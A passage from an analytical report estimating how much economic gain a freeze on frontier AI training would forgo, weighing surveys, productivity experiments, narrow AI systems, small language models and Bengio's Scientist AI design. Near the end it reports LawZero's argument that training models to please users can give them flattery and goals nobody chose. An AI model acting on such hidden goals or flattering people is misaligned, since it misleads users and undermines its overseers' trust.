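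Managers report much smaller gains. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of their firms had adopted AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Workers may be overestimating the time they save, or spending it on things that do not increase output. Either way, hours saved are not a reliable measure of output gained, so the estimates below are probably too high.

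The most direct evidence that existing models have unused potential comes from differences in AI use between people who do similar jobs. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that in 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of job tasks, at least one worker in five uses generative AI, but in most of these cases fewer than half do. Measures of how well AI suits a job explain only about half of the variation between workers, and some people use AI for many more tasks than colleagues with similar work. If the lighter users could gain as much from AI as the heavier users do, they could do so with existing models.

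### Why diffusion takes so long

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, such as the large language model, developing products that use it, adopting those products as a person or firm, and reorganising whole industries around it. Scaling speeds up invention, but each later stage has its own speed limit because people have to learn, companies have to change how they work, and regulators have to decide what to allow.

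Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electric motor. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with a motor gained little. Large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings around small motors at each machine and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Work in which mistakes have serious consequences changes even more slowly. They mention a widely used program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases once hospitals used it.

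If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a freeze of two or three years would reduce output only slightly at first, because firms would still be reorganising around the models they already had. The loss would come later, when firms would otherwise have been reorganising around the models that the freeze prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor do not recommend a slowdown. They want governments to make society more resilient to AI, and they think that trying to restrict who can build it would probably backfire.

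A sceptic of premise 1 could reply that firms hold back because the models still make too many mistakes, in which case diffusion depends on scaling and a freeze would slow it too. The surveys don't settle this, since the rise in Census adoption after May 2026 might reflect either better models or firms finishing their trials. But frontier models improved a great deal between McKinsey's last two surveys, and smaller organisations were no more likely to be scaling up their use of agents in the second than in the first, so better models alone were evidently not enough for them.

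### What the newest models earn

Prices suggest that some buyers are not content with last year's models, although many should be if existing models could provide most of the gain. Dean Ball, who helped to draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in June 2026 that developers recoup "a significant fraction" of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was arguing against government restrictions on new releases, and he gave no figure for the fraction. He also has an interest in the question, having announced that he would build a policy team at OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

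Even so, the pattern he describes is plausible, and it means that some customers will pay a premium for the newest model over the previous one. It is weaker evidence of how much the economy gains. When competition removes the premium, the developer earns less, but customers can do the same work at a lower price, and more of them can afford it. High revenue in the months after a release shows who captures the early gain, but a model could still produce most of its economic value later, through diffusion, when it is no longer very profitable.

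At the other end of the market, 73 percent of the small businesses that use AI in the Goldman Sachs survey rely on free tools or spend less than $100 a month, and only 18 percent use agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026). A freeze would hardly affect these firms at first. It would mainly hurt customers whose work is at the limit of what models can do, most likely large enterprises with many agents. If a few such customers provide most of a laboratory's revenue, a freeze could hurt the laboratory badly even if most users noticed nothing.

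According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), Ball also thinks that models anyone can download speed up adoption but reduce the incentive to pay for the next expensive training run. He sees this as a problem, but an advocate of a slowdown might welcome it despite the added risk of misuse, since the economy would get more use out of existing capability while the frontier advanced less.

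### The falling price of an existing capability

A fixed level of capability becomes cheaper every year, so people could afford to do more with AI even if its capability stopped improving. How fast the price falls depends on the measure. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, cites a report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found the price of models that reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of ten a year. *The Price of Progress* found that better algorithms and cheaper chips together lower the price by a factor of 4.5 a year.

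The effect of a slowdown on this fall in prices depends on how much of the fall requires continued progress at the frontier. If a long task for an agent costs $100 to run today, after three years it would cost about $1.10 at the combined rate of 4.5-fold a year, about $3.70 if only algorithms improved, at threefold a year, and about $30 if only chips did. Chips would keep improving under a cap on training as long as demand for running existing models justified the investment. Ball warns that investors in the largest data centres are counting on a world market for the best American models, so a strict freeze might reduce that investment and slow the fall in prices.

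Algorithms are a harder case because much of the fall in price comes from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one. Engineers can make a model cheaper to run without a stronger one, for instance by storing its weights with less precision, but during a freeze developers could distil only the models that already exist. They probably have several years of work left in compressing those models, though Aguirre's counting rules would forbid copies of any model that had used its full allowance.

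Price hardly matters any more for short tasks. In one of Merali's experiments, the models that helped translators with nearly 1,400 texts cost less than a dollar to run in total. Price does matter for agents that work for hours, and McKinsey's survey found that companies were having to deal with the cost of AI. The price per token (the unit of text for which providers charge) can also be a poor guide to the cost of a task. Chizhik reports Ball's complaint that a leading Chinese model uses so many tokens that it may not be cheap per completed task.

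### Merali's experiment with translators

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) compared people doing the same work with different models to find out what a stronger model adds. For the first experiment, he recruited 300 professional translators who work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and randomly assigned each of them to one of 13 language models or to no model. They first translated a text without help, to measure their skill, and then five more, each of which took about ten minutes. Three experienced translators graded the results out of seven, and a grade of six or more earned a bonus.

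Translators with a model took 414 seconds per text on average, and those without took 601, a saving of 31 percent. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators took 12.3 percent less time, scored a quarter of a point higher and earned 16.1 percent more per minute. When Merali measured time on a logarithmic scale, this time saving was nearer 9 percent. The slower half of the translators gained 21.1 percent from a tenfold increase, compared with 4.9 percent for the faster half.

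Random assignment makes the groups of workers comparable, but the models still differed in more than training compute. Those trained with more compute were generally also newer, with better algorithms and data, so the experiment's estimate of the effect of compute includes the effects of these other improvements. The experiment also covered only one profession, to which AI is unusually well suited, and models whose training compute varied by only a little more than a factor of 100.

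### Merali's experiment with consultants, analysts and managers

The second experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), was larger and was designed to separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through the online platform Prolific. About 90 percent of applicants failed the screening. Participants again worked with one of 13 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, or with none. They revised financial reports, evaluated supplier contracts, analysed test results and made slides, taking about 26 minutes per task. They earned $15 for each acceptable piece of work, and double that if it was graded at least five out of seven.

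Access to any model raised earnings per minute by 81 percent before bonuses and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Merali compared the models by release date and found that each additional year of progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. The reduction was 10.7 percent a year in analytical and writing tasks. It was 4.8 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in what he calls agentic tasks, which required several steps in other software, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

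The agentic result deserves little weight in a debate about agents. Participants had a chatbot that could only exchange text with them, so they had to carry out the steps in other software themselves. The experiment measured how much a chatbot's advice helps a person with such tasks, not what happens when a firm hands the whole task to an agent, which is the use large companies were expanding by 2026.

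Merali then compared the models by training compute. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a reduction of about 6 percent in task time. Compute had been growing about sixfold a year, so it accounted for 4.8 of the total 8.3 percentage points a year. He attributed the remaining 3.5 points to better algorithms, although they would also include any improvement in how people use the models. The abstract gives the shares as 56 percent for compute and 44 percent for algorithms, but the rounded figures above imply 58 and 42.

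The estimate for compute is very imprecise. Its p-value is 0.31, so its standard error is about as large as the estimate, and the data are compatible with compute contributing nothing or everything. Models with more compute were often newer in this comparison too, so the share for compute may include some of the effect of better algorithms. The split agrees with the calculation in the previous section, in which frozen compute left about 41 percent of the pace, but this is weak support because both numbers have wide margins. The paper may also cover only part of the study. It reports on thirteen models and three professions, while a registration by Merali, apparently for the same research, lists sixteen models and also includes solicitors and software engineers.

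A further result complicates premise 1. When the models did the analytical tasks alone, their grades rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best model scored above 6. People working with the models scored about 4.35, whichever one they used, because they improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse.

The experiment's results can support either side. When people edit the output, a stronger model makes them faster but does not improve their work, so a freeze would sacrifice less of the economic gain than one would expect from benchmark scores. The best models in the experiment could also have produced much better work than their users delivered, so firms could still improve quality without any new model. But the simplest way to do that is to use the model's answer unedited. People would then be less involved in the work, and the model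 would become less like a tool and more like an agent. Advocates of tool AI would have to find ways to keep people in charge without lowering the quality.

### What a three-year freeze would cost

Merali's estimates allow a rough calculation of how a freeze would affect the time a worker needs for a task already done with a model's help. If models improve at the usual rate, the time falls by 8 percent a year, to about 78 percent of today's level after three years. If compute is frozen but algorithms continue to improve, it falls by 3.5 percent a year, to about 90 percent. If all progress stops, the time doesn't change. Freezing all research compute would have nearly the same effect as stopping all progress. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such a freeze slows progress to a tenth of the normal pace in the long run, and at that pace the task would still take about 98 percent of today's time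 after three years.

These reductions apply only to work that people do with AI, so the table multiplies them by the share of working hours spent on that work. It uses three shares: the share in mid-2026, twice that share, and a fifth of all hours.

| Share of hours worked with AI | Hours saved by three years of normal progress | Hours saved if only compute is frozen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
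| 6.3% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 12.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

At today's level of use, the American economy would lose about 0.8 percent of working hours over three years of frozen compute, or a quarter of a percent a year. If all progress stopped, the loss would be 1.4 percent, close to half a percent a year. The hypothetical half a percentage point in this report's opening example is therefore a reasonable figure for a complete stop.

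The table also shows that diffusion increases the gains lost to a freeze, because a better model is worth more when more people use it. But diffusion also brings gains without better models. The share of hours worked with AI has been growing fast enough to double in about three years. If new users save as much time as present users do, doubling it would save another 2.2 percent of hours with today's models. Normal progress would save a further 2.8 percent, for a total of 5.0. With compute frozen, the total would be about 3.5, and with no progress it would be 2.2. A three-year cap on compute would therefore preserve most of the gain, about 70 percent, while a complete stop would preserve about 44 percent. These proportions would fall as the freeze went on, because the share of hours worked with AI cannot keep doubling.

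The true loss could be smaller, because there is little sign in the worker survey that better models save more time per hour of use. People saved about 0.39 hours for each hour they worked with AI in late 2024 and about 0.35 in mid-2026, even though models improved in between. Newer users may have had less to gain, and the survey's top bracket, "more than 4" hours, may hide large savings. But an effect of 8 percent a year should have raised the figure.

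The loss could also be larger, because the calculation leaves out work that current models cannot do at all. If a model solves an open problem in mathematics or finds a new drug, the calculation counts only the time the model saves on existing tasks.

### The extrapolation to 20 percent

Merali's paper estimates that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20 percent in a decade. He uses a method from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects, the saving on each task and the share of labour in costs. Acemoglu put these at 19.9, 27 and 57 percent. He also assumed that AI would be cheap enough to use in only 23 percent of the affected tasks, which reduced his estimate of the productivity gain to about 0.7 percent.

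Merali dropped the 23 percent, since language models cost so little to run, and replaced the 27 percent with results from his experiment. He started from the 81 percent gain in earnings per minute and added five years of progress at 8 percent, to represent the average over the decade:

1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 ≈ 175%

0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 ≈ 20%

Merali's formula can also be used to estimate how much of the total gain depends on better models. If progress stopped today and existing models spread to all the affected tasks, the gain would be 0.199 × 0.813 × 0.57, or about 9 percent, which is nearly half of the total. If compute were frozen but algorithms kept improving by 3.5 percent a year, the gain would be about 13 percent, or two thirds of the total.

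However, the method uses productivity gains where Acemoglu's formula requires cost savings, which cannot exceed 100 percent. This affects both the total and the proportions. A worker who becomes 175 percent more productive needs 36 percent of the time to do the same work, a saving of 64 percent. Using savings instead of productivity gains lowers the estimates.

| Progress over the decade | Merali's formula | With cost savings |
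|---|---|---|
| None, but existing models spread fully | 9% | 5% |
| Algorithms only | 13% | 6% |
| Compute and algorithms | 20% | 7% |

The correction supports premise 1. With it, existing models provide about 70 percent of the gain, and a freeze on compute alone would preserve about 85 percent. Once a model has nearly halved the time a task takes, even large further improvements save fewer hours than the first model did. The 81 percent figure is also an average over 13 models, some from 2023, so it probably understates what the best existing models can do.

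Even the 7 percent estimate assumes that people will use AI for every affected task and gain as much as the participants did on half-hour tasks. Other forecasters expect less. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that productivity and GDP will be 1.5 percent higher by 2035, but warns that the data are still limited.

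Premise 1 depends most on the assumption that AI affects 19.9 percent of tasks. The figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, and Merali keeps it fixed for ten years, so stronger models speed up the same tasks but never take on new ones. If a decade of scaling instead doubled the share of affected tasks to about 40 percent, and the share stayed the same without scaling, the corrected gain with normal progress would be about 14 percent. Existing models would still provide a gain of 5 percent, so the portion of the gain that needs no stronger model would drop from 70 percent to about 35 percent.

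Benchmarks give some reason to expect the share to grow. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had drawn from their own work, and found that frontier models were improving roughly linearly over time. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) predicts that progress on such tests will bring real usefulness, but notes that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model could do the whole job. A model that still needs someone to define its tasks and check its work mostly speeds up what people already do with AI, so a freeze on such models would give up fairly little economic gain. A freeze on models that could take over whole jobs would give up far more, and economic growth models that include this possibility estimate much larger losses.

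## Narrow and specialised AI as a substitute

A halt that outlasted the gains from existing language models would depend on premise 2, that other kinds of AI can provide much of what further scaling would have. The best evidence for this premise comes from narrow systems, some of which already outperform people or older software. Their contribution to economic output is harder to establish, because evaluators usually count errors, papers or crashes instead of money.

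### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The shape the chain folds into determines how the protein works in a cell and which drugs can bind to it. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) counts about 130,000 unique structures that laboratories have solved since the 1970s, while databases hold the amino-acid sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins.

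Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the protein with related proteins in other species and looks for positions in the chain that tend to change together, because such positions probably touch once the chain has folded. A neural network, trained on structures that laboratories had already solved, combines these clues into a three-dimensional model. In July 2021 DeepMind put hundreds of thousands of predictions online for free. AlphaFold 3 also covers other molecules that bind to proteins, including potential drugs and poisons.

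AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are nearly as accurate as experimental ones, and biologists use them widely. Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold. To measure the effect on research, Hill and Stein used a set of 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The predictions added little to what biologists knew about those proteins, but a great deal to what they knew about the rest. After the release, papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to papers on solved ones. By 2024 the difference exceeded 35 percent, according to NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026). Because the comparison is relative, some of the increase may come from biologists who would otherwise have studied different proteins.

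Laboratories still solve as many protein structures by experiment as they did before AlphaFold. Among new structures with no previously solved relative, more than half now start from an AlphaFold prediction.

AlphaFold's economic value is much less certain. Hill and Stein used published experiments that test whether a molecule binds to a given protein, and found no increase in early drug research on the newly covered proteins. Their estimate is imprecise, and drug companies often keep such experiments private. The Innovation Growth Lab, which had DeepMind's support but controlled its own analysis, studied patents and clinical articles and found a "moderate and mixed" effect. A large benefit could still appear because drugs take so long to develop, but there is no sound estimate of the economic value yet.

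### Weather forecasts

Conventional forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into a grid and solve the equations of physics for each cell. A machine-learned model instead learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes from one recorded date to the next, as Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*. To forecast several days ahead, it repeats this step, starting each time from its own last prediction. Early models produced overly smooth maps that lacked small-scale features, partly because training for a low average error favours a blurred forecast over a sharp one that may be slightly misplaced.

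The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running an AI weather model every day in February 2025. It added a version that produces 51 possible forecasts in July and upgraded both in May 2026. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, this can mean an extra day of useful warning. ECMWF evaluates its own forecasts, but a committee from its member states reviews the results.

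The physics model is still necessary. It has a grid spacing of 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for the learned model. The learned model predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better but tends to underestimate their strength. The physics model has also improved, and in 2025 ECMWF recorded its largest gain in skill for over a decade.

Once trained, the learned model needs very little computation, so ECMWF gets better forecasts at lower cost. Their value to everyone else depends on how people use them. An extra day's notice of a storm is worth a lot to an electricity company that can move repair crews, but nothing to a farmer whose crop is already in the ground. ECMWF measures forecast errors, and there is no sound estimate of how much the improvement adds to economic output.

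### Self-driving taxis

A self-driving car detects its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, predicts how nearby vehicles and people will move, and repeatedly plans a path. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest self-driving taxi service in the United States. Narrow AI systems can be agents rather than tools. Waymo's cars, for example, drive themselves but cannot do anything else.

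According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82 percent. Waymo makes this comparison itself, but regulators require it to report the crashes, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Waymo raises the human figure because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles.

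Waymo's business is less impressive than its safety record. It provided 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, up 50 percent in a year, according to state regulators' data analysed in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But in the third quarter 47.9 percent of the miles carried no passenger, and remote staff had to help a car about four times per hundred rides. Across the country, Waymo provided 500,000 paid rides a week in March, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. That is about 0.3 percent of Uber's total, which is over a million passenger trips an hour worldwide.

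Fares also overstate the economic gain, because many passengers would otherwise have paid a human driver. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites an analysis by the data company Gridwise, which found that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. Other things also changed over that period, so the decline may not be due to Waymo. No sound estimate of the net value exists. It would have to include the injuries avoided, the drivers' lost income and the cost of the cars.

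### Cooling for data centres

Google's data-centre cooling system is an industrial example of narrow AI. Neural networks trained on sensor records predict how changes to pumps, fans or chillers will affect energy use. In 2016 the system recommended settings to the operators, and Google reported that cooling took about 40 percent less energy. Carrying out the recommendations took the operators too much effort, so by 2018 the system was adjusting the equipment directly, within limits that engineers had set. Google then reported average energy savings of about 30 percent.

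These are the company's own figures, and they cover a much smaller part of the electricity bill than running the computers does. They are not an estimate of what such systems add to industry as a whole. The more general lesson comes from the change from recommending to acting, which turned a tool into an agent for ordinary business reasons.

All four systems had a large store of past examples and a clear measure of success, which most office work lacks. AlphaFold learned from an archive of protein structures that would cost about $13 billion to replace, at $100,000 a structure. Nobody has an archive like that for negotiating with suppliers or answering complaints. A small language model needs far fewer examples, because it has already learned to read and write from general text.

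### Fitting a small language model to one task

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

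One argument for specialised models starts from how agents work. An agent may call a language model dozens of times during a job, and many of those calls are for the same narrow task, such as sorting a request into a category or filling in a form for another program to read. A general model can do this, but most of its abilities go unused.

They propose that a company first record the calls its agent makes and remove personal data from them. Software then groups similar calls to reveal recurring tasks. For each task, engineers choose a small model and train it further on the recorded examples, of which 10,000 to 100,000 are usually enough. They can keep the original weights fixed and train only a small set of additional ones, which takes a few hours on a graphics chip. They can also distil the large model into the small one. The company then replaces the large model for that task and repeats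 the process as its needs change.

Belcak and colleagues estimated how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agents.

| Agent | What it does | Calls a small model could handle |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Imitates a software company, with roles such as architect and engineer | 60% |
| Open Operator | Automates workflows across online services | 40% |
| Cradle | Operates computer programs through screenshots and simulated clicks | 70% |

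These percentages are the researchers' judgements, based on what each agent uses its language model for and which uses seemed routine. They did not test them by replacing any calls and measuring the result. They work at Nvidia, which makes the chips that run both large and small models, so it is hard to know which conclusion would benefit the company. The researchers also grant that planning, debugging and handling unfamiliar errors would still need a large model, at least at first.

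### Tests of substitution in 2026

*Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a home-automation system already in use, with 280 cases drawn from a household and an office. The system makes five kinds of call: sorting a message into one of four categories, identifying the type of action a user wants, choosing the devices to switch, planning longer automations, and writing the code for those automations.

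The best model that ran locally got 90.7 percent right overall, compared with 95.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. The gap was statistically significant only for writing code, where the local model solved 40 of 50 cases and Claude solved all 50. The lack of a significant gap on other tasks doesn't show that the models are equally good at them. In switching devices, the two models differed on five of 116 cases, and Claude was right in all five. The local model has 26 billion parameters, well over Belcak and colleagues' rough limit. The best of the five smallest models scored 78.6 percent.

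A live trial tested how the parts work together. Kasnesis and colleagues excluded three cases with faults unrelated to the models, leaving 43. The system succeeded in 39 of these when Claude handled every call. It also succeeded in 39 when Claude did only the planning and code, at 28 percent of the cost. With local models throughout, it succeeded in 35. Averages hide some of the small models' errors. When a request named a device the building did not have, one small model still issued a command in 87 percent of cases. Across all the models, about three quarters of such commands were for a real device other than the one requested.

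In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the small models as they were and changed the harness, the software around them. They had a frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, analyse a small model's failures, then rewrite its instructions, remove tools it didn't need and add automatic checks. The table gives success rates for the best small model on five of the seven business tasks, and the average for all seven.

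| Task | Small model, standard harness | Small model, adapted harness | Frontier model, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding anomalies in sensor data | 5% | 99% | 99% |
| Approving budget requests | 75% | 98% | 97% |
| Reorganising program code | 32% | 65% | 86% |
| Monitoring product stock | 5% | 59% | 87% |
| Administering a shopping site | 1% | 46% | 77% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 31% | 80% | 90% |

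The small model cost 4 percent as much to run as the frontier model. It matched the larger model on tasks where every case followed the same procedure, but fell well short where cases differed or required it to keep track of a lot of text. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of variety directly by mixing more and more kinds of workflow into two of the tasks. The success rate with an adapted harness fell from 89 to 68 percent.

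Commercial experience suggests that the training step is hard to skip. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes a company whose engineers tried five small models without further training and found none good enough. One produced malformed instructions to other software in 23 percent of cases. The engineers instead designed the behaviour with a large model, where changes took minutes, and then trained a small model on the large model's output.

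In these last two cases, a large general model either designed the small one's instructions or supplied the examples. This dependence is no obstacle during a two-year delay, since the large models would still be available, but it matters more for a lasting halt. When a small model takes over an existing model's work, that work becomes cheaper and firms will do more of it, but they do not gain the new abilities that further scaling would have brought. So far, the evidence on small models supports premise 1 better than premise 2.

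### Why general models sell

The main objection to relying on specialised AI is that much paid knowledge work consists of small, varied tasks. An office manager may summarise a contract, correct a spreadsheet and answer an angry customer before lunch. No single task takes long enough to justify buying a separate product, but a general model can help with all of them.

In a radiology screening clinic, every patient has the same kind of chest X-ray, and the doctor decides whether it shows a suspicious spot. An image classifier fits this work almost perfectly. Radiologists in a general hospital also read many other kinds of scan, write letters to family doctors, decide who needs the next free appointment and discuss difficult cases with surgeons.

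Suppose the hospital's radiologists spend a tenth of their time on chest X-rays, and the classifier halves that, saving 5 percent of their hours. If letters, scheduling and preparation for meetings take up half their time, a general model that speeds these up by only a fifth saves 10 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a hospital can reasonably pay more for the general model, even if it does none of its tasks as well as the classifier reads X-rays. In the screening clinic, the same comparison would strongly favour the classifier.

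The cost of building specialised systems supports this objection less than it used to. Yang and colleagues spent $20 on each search for a better harness and recovered the cost after 13 uses on average. They needed 40 example cases with answers that a program could check. Many office tasks recur far more than 13 times, so specialised versions would be worthwhile if somebody wrote the examples. But a general model remains the practical choice for a task that comes up twice a year, or one whose result only an experienced person can judge.

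### Joining narrow systems together

Under the services model in Drexler's 2019 report, a hospital could buy a collection of narrow systems and connect them. Drexler pictures possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of that space, and software passes a new request to the service whose region is nearest. If none is near enough, developers train a new service, so the collection becomes more general although no single component does. In a larger project, such as designing a spacecraft, some services would propose designs, others would test and criticise them, and people would choose among the results.

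*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an essay written for a prize competition, claims that with equal data and computing power, 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform one general system on any real business or military objective. It offers no test of this claim. The essay also argues that a network whose weights no longer change cannot carry out a long plan, because it cannot keep track of which steps it has finished. But language-model agents have carried out long plans with fixed weights, because the software around them records each step and gives the record back to the model.

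Critics of the services model argue that whatever coordinates the services may itself have to be general. In the hospital, a classifier can mark a scan as suspicious, ordinary software can move the patient up the queue, and a small language model can draft the letter. This works without a general model because someone has worked out the sequence in advance. But another patient might have a pacemaker, be about to move abroad, and have a surgeon who disagrees with the first report. The coordinator would then have to interpret medical information, travel plans and the surgeon's letter together to decide which services to use and in what order.

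The available experiments fit this distinction. In the home-automation system, a four-way classification and fixed code were enough to direct each request, but new automations worked best when a large model planned them. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) tested agents in which a larger model controls the task by writing a program, and a small one interprets pieces of text while the program runs. With the best of three larger models, adding the small one raised success from 13.8 to 48.3 percent on the tasks where the larger model chose to use it.

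Small models have had less success working in teams. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared models with fewer than 10 billion parameters working alone, with tools and in teams. A single model with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while teams cost more and gained little. None of the successful harnesses in Yang and colleagues' study divided the work among several agents. Both results may change as small models improve.

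A person can also coordinate the narrow systems, as the radiologist does today. Advocates of tool AI want this, but it means that the supply of radiologists continues to limit how many patients the hospital can treat. Under a cap on training compute, the hospital could instead use an existing general model as the coordinator, so the critics' point only slightly weakens the case for a delay. The point is a serious problem for anyone who wants narrow AI to replace general AI. A collection of narrow systems can handle only what its coordinator can understand, so developers would still have a commercial reason to make the coordinator more capable.

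### How much of the economy each could reach

No published estimate compares these cases on one scale. The size of the American activities they affect gives a rough upper limit for each.

| Case | Activity it could affect | Approximate size | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Medical and health research | 1% of GDP | Basic biology and drug trials still take years |
| Weather forecasting | Farming, construction, transport and utilities | 10% of GDP | Better forecasts change only some decisions |
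| Self-driving vehicles | Paid driving | Under 2% of GDP | Vehicles, permits and remote staff cost money |
| Industrial control | Manufacturing and utilities | 12% of GDP | Savings fall mainly on energy |
| Small language models | Routine part of the tasks that language models affect | 8% to 14% of work tasks | They mostly match existing models |

The 1.7 percent figure for driving assumes that about 3 percent of workers drive for a living, that they earn average wages, and that labour accounts for 57 percent of costs. The last row applies Belcak and colleagues' range of 40 to 70 percent to the 19.9 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate. This is generous because it treats calls to a model as if they were tasks at work.

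The gains would be far smaller than the value of the activities affected. If better forecasts raised output in weather-sensitive industries by a tenth of a percent, GDP would rise by a hundredth of a percent. Medical research is the most likely exception, since a single successful drug can be worth many times what it cost to find. Much of that value is in longer lives, which GDP barely reflects. GDP also barely reflects the benefit of preventing injuries with safer cars.

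Gains from narrow AI can replace lost growth only if a slowdown brings them sooner, because narrow systems are already spreading while language models scale. Money and researchers freed from frontier training might help in fields that lack good models. They would help AlphaFold less, because biologists still have to work out which proteins matter in disease before they can put its predictions to use. They would also help Waymo less, because it has more cars on California's roads than it can fill with passengers.

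## General AI built on other principles

A collection of narrow systems needs a coordinator that understands what they all do, and the best coordinators so far are large language models. Several research groups are trying to achieve that breadth with other designs. Some of these designs would replace the language model, while others contain one or would take about as much computation to train. A design that needs a frontier language model does not support premise 2, because its success would be a reason to build better frontier models.

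### Scientist AI, a predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. He objects to training language models first to imitate people and then to give answers that users like. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both steps can give a system goals that nobody chose, since people have goals of their own and flattery can win approval. Scientist AI would only estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no preference about what happens as a result.

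*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the original design, which has two parts. A world model generates possible causal explanations of the data, and an inference machine uses them to calculate probabilities, keeping no memory between questions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed this design into a three-stage process.

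The first stage, contextualisation, rewrites the training text to record who claimed what. If a manufacturer claims on its website that a drug lowers blood pressure, the training data will state that the manufacturer made this claim on a certain date, which is true even if the drug doesn't work. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

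In the second stage, a neural network learns to estimate probabilities from these records. For every claim, it has to consider that one possible explanation for why somebody made the claim is that it is true. Another is that the manufacturer wants to sell the drug. If three independent hospitals also report lower blood pressure, a drug that works would explain all four reports, so the estimated probability that it works should rise. The network can answer a question directly, or a second component, the Explainer, can first propose intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The network then estimates the probability of each statement and combines the results. People can read the statements to see the basis for the answer.

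In the third stage, ordinary code decides whether to release the answer. It asks the predictor how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. Suppose that releasing it would raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. The code compares the logarithms of the odds:

ln(0.002 / 0.998) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 0.69

If the designers had set the limit at 0.5, the code would withhold this answer.

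Training must never select one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of their answers, a condition that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. The predictor may still learn to forecast what an answer would cause.

LawZero's list of research includes no results from a working Scientist AI. The only experiment on the list tested whether existing open language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. Bengio and colleagues state what contextualisation must achieve but give no algorithm for it, and they leave empirical tests to future work. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described Scientist AI as still being built. LawZero does have money to continue. It has C$300 million in backing from Canada and Germany for staff and computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s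 LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In July, LawZero (2026) also announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia.

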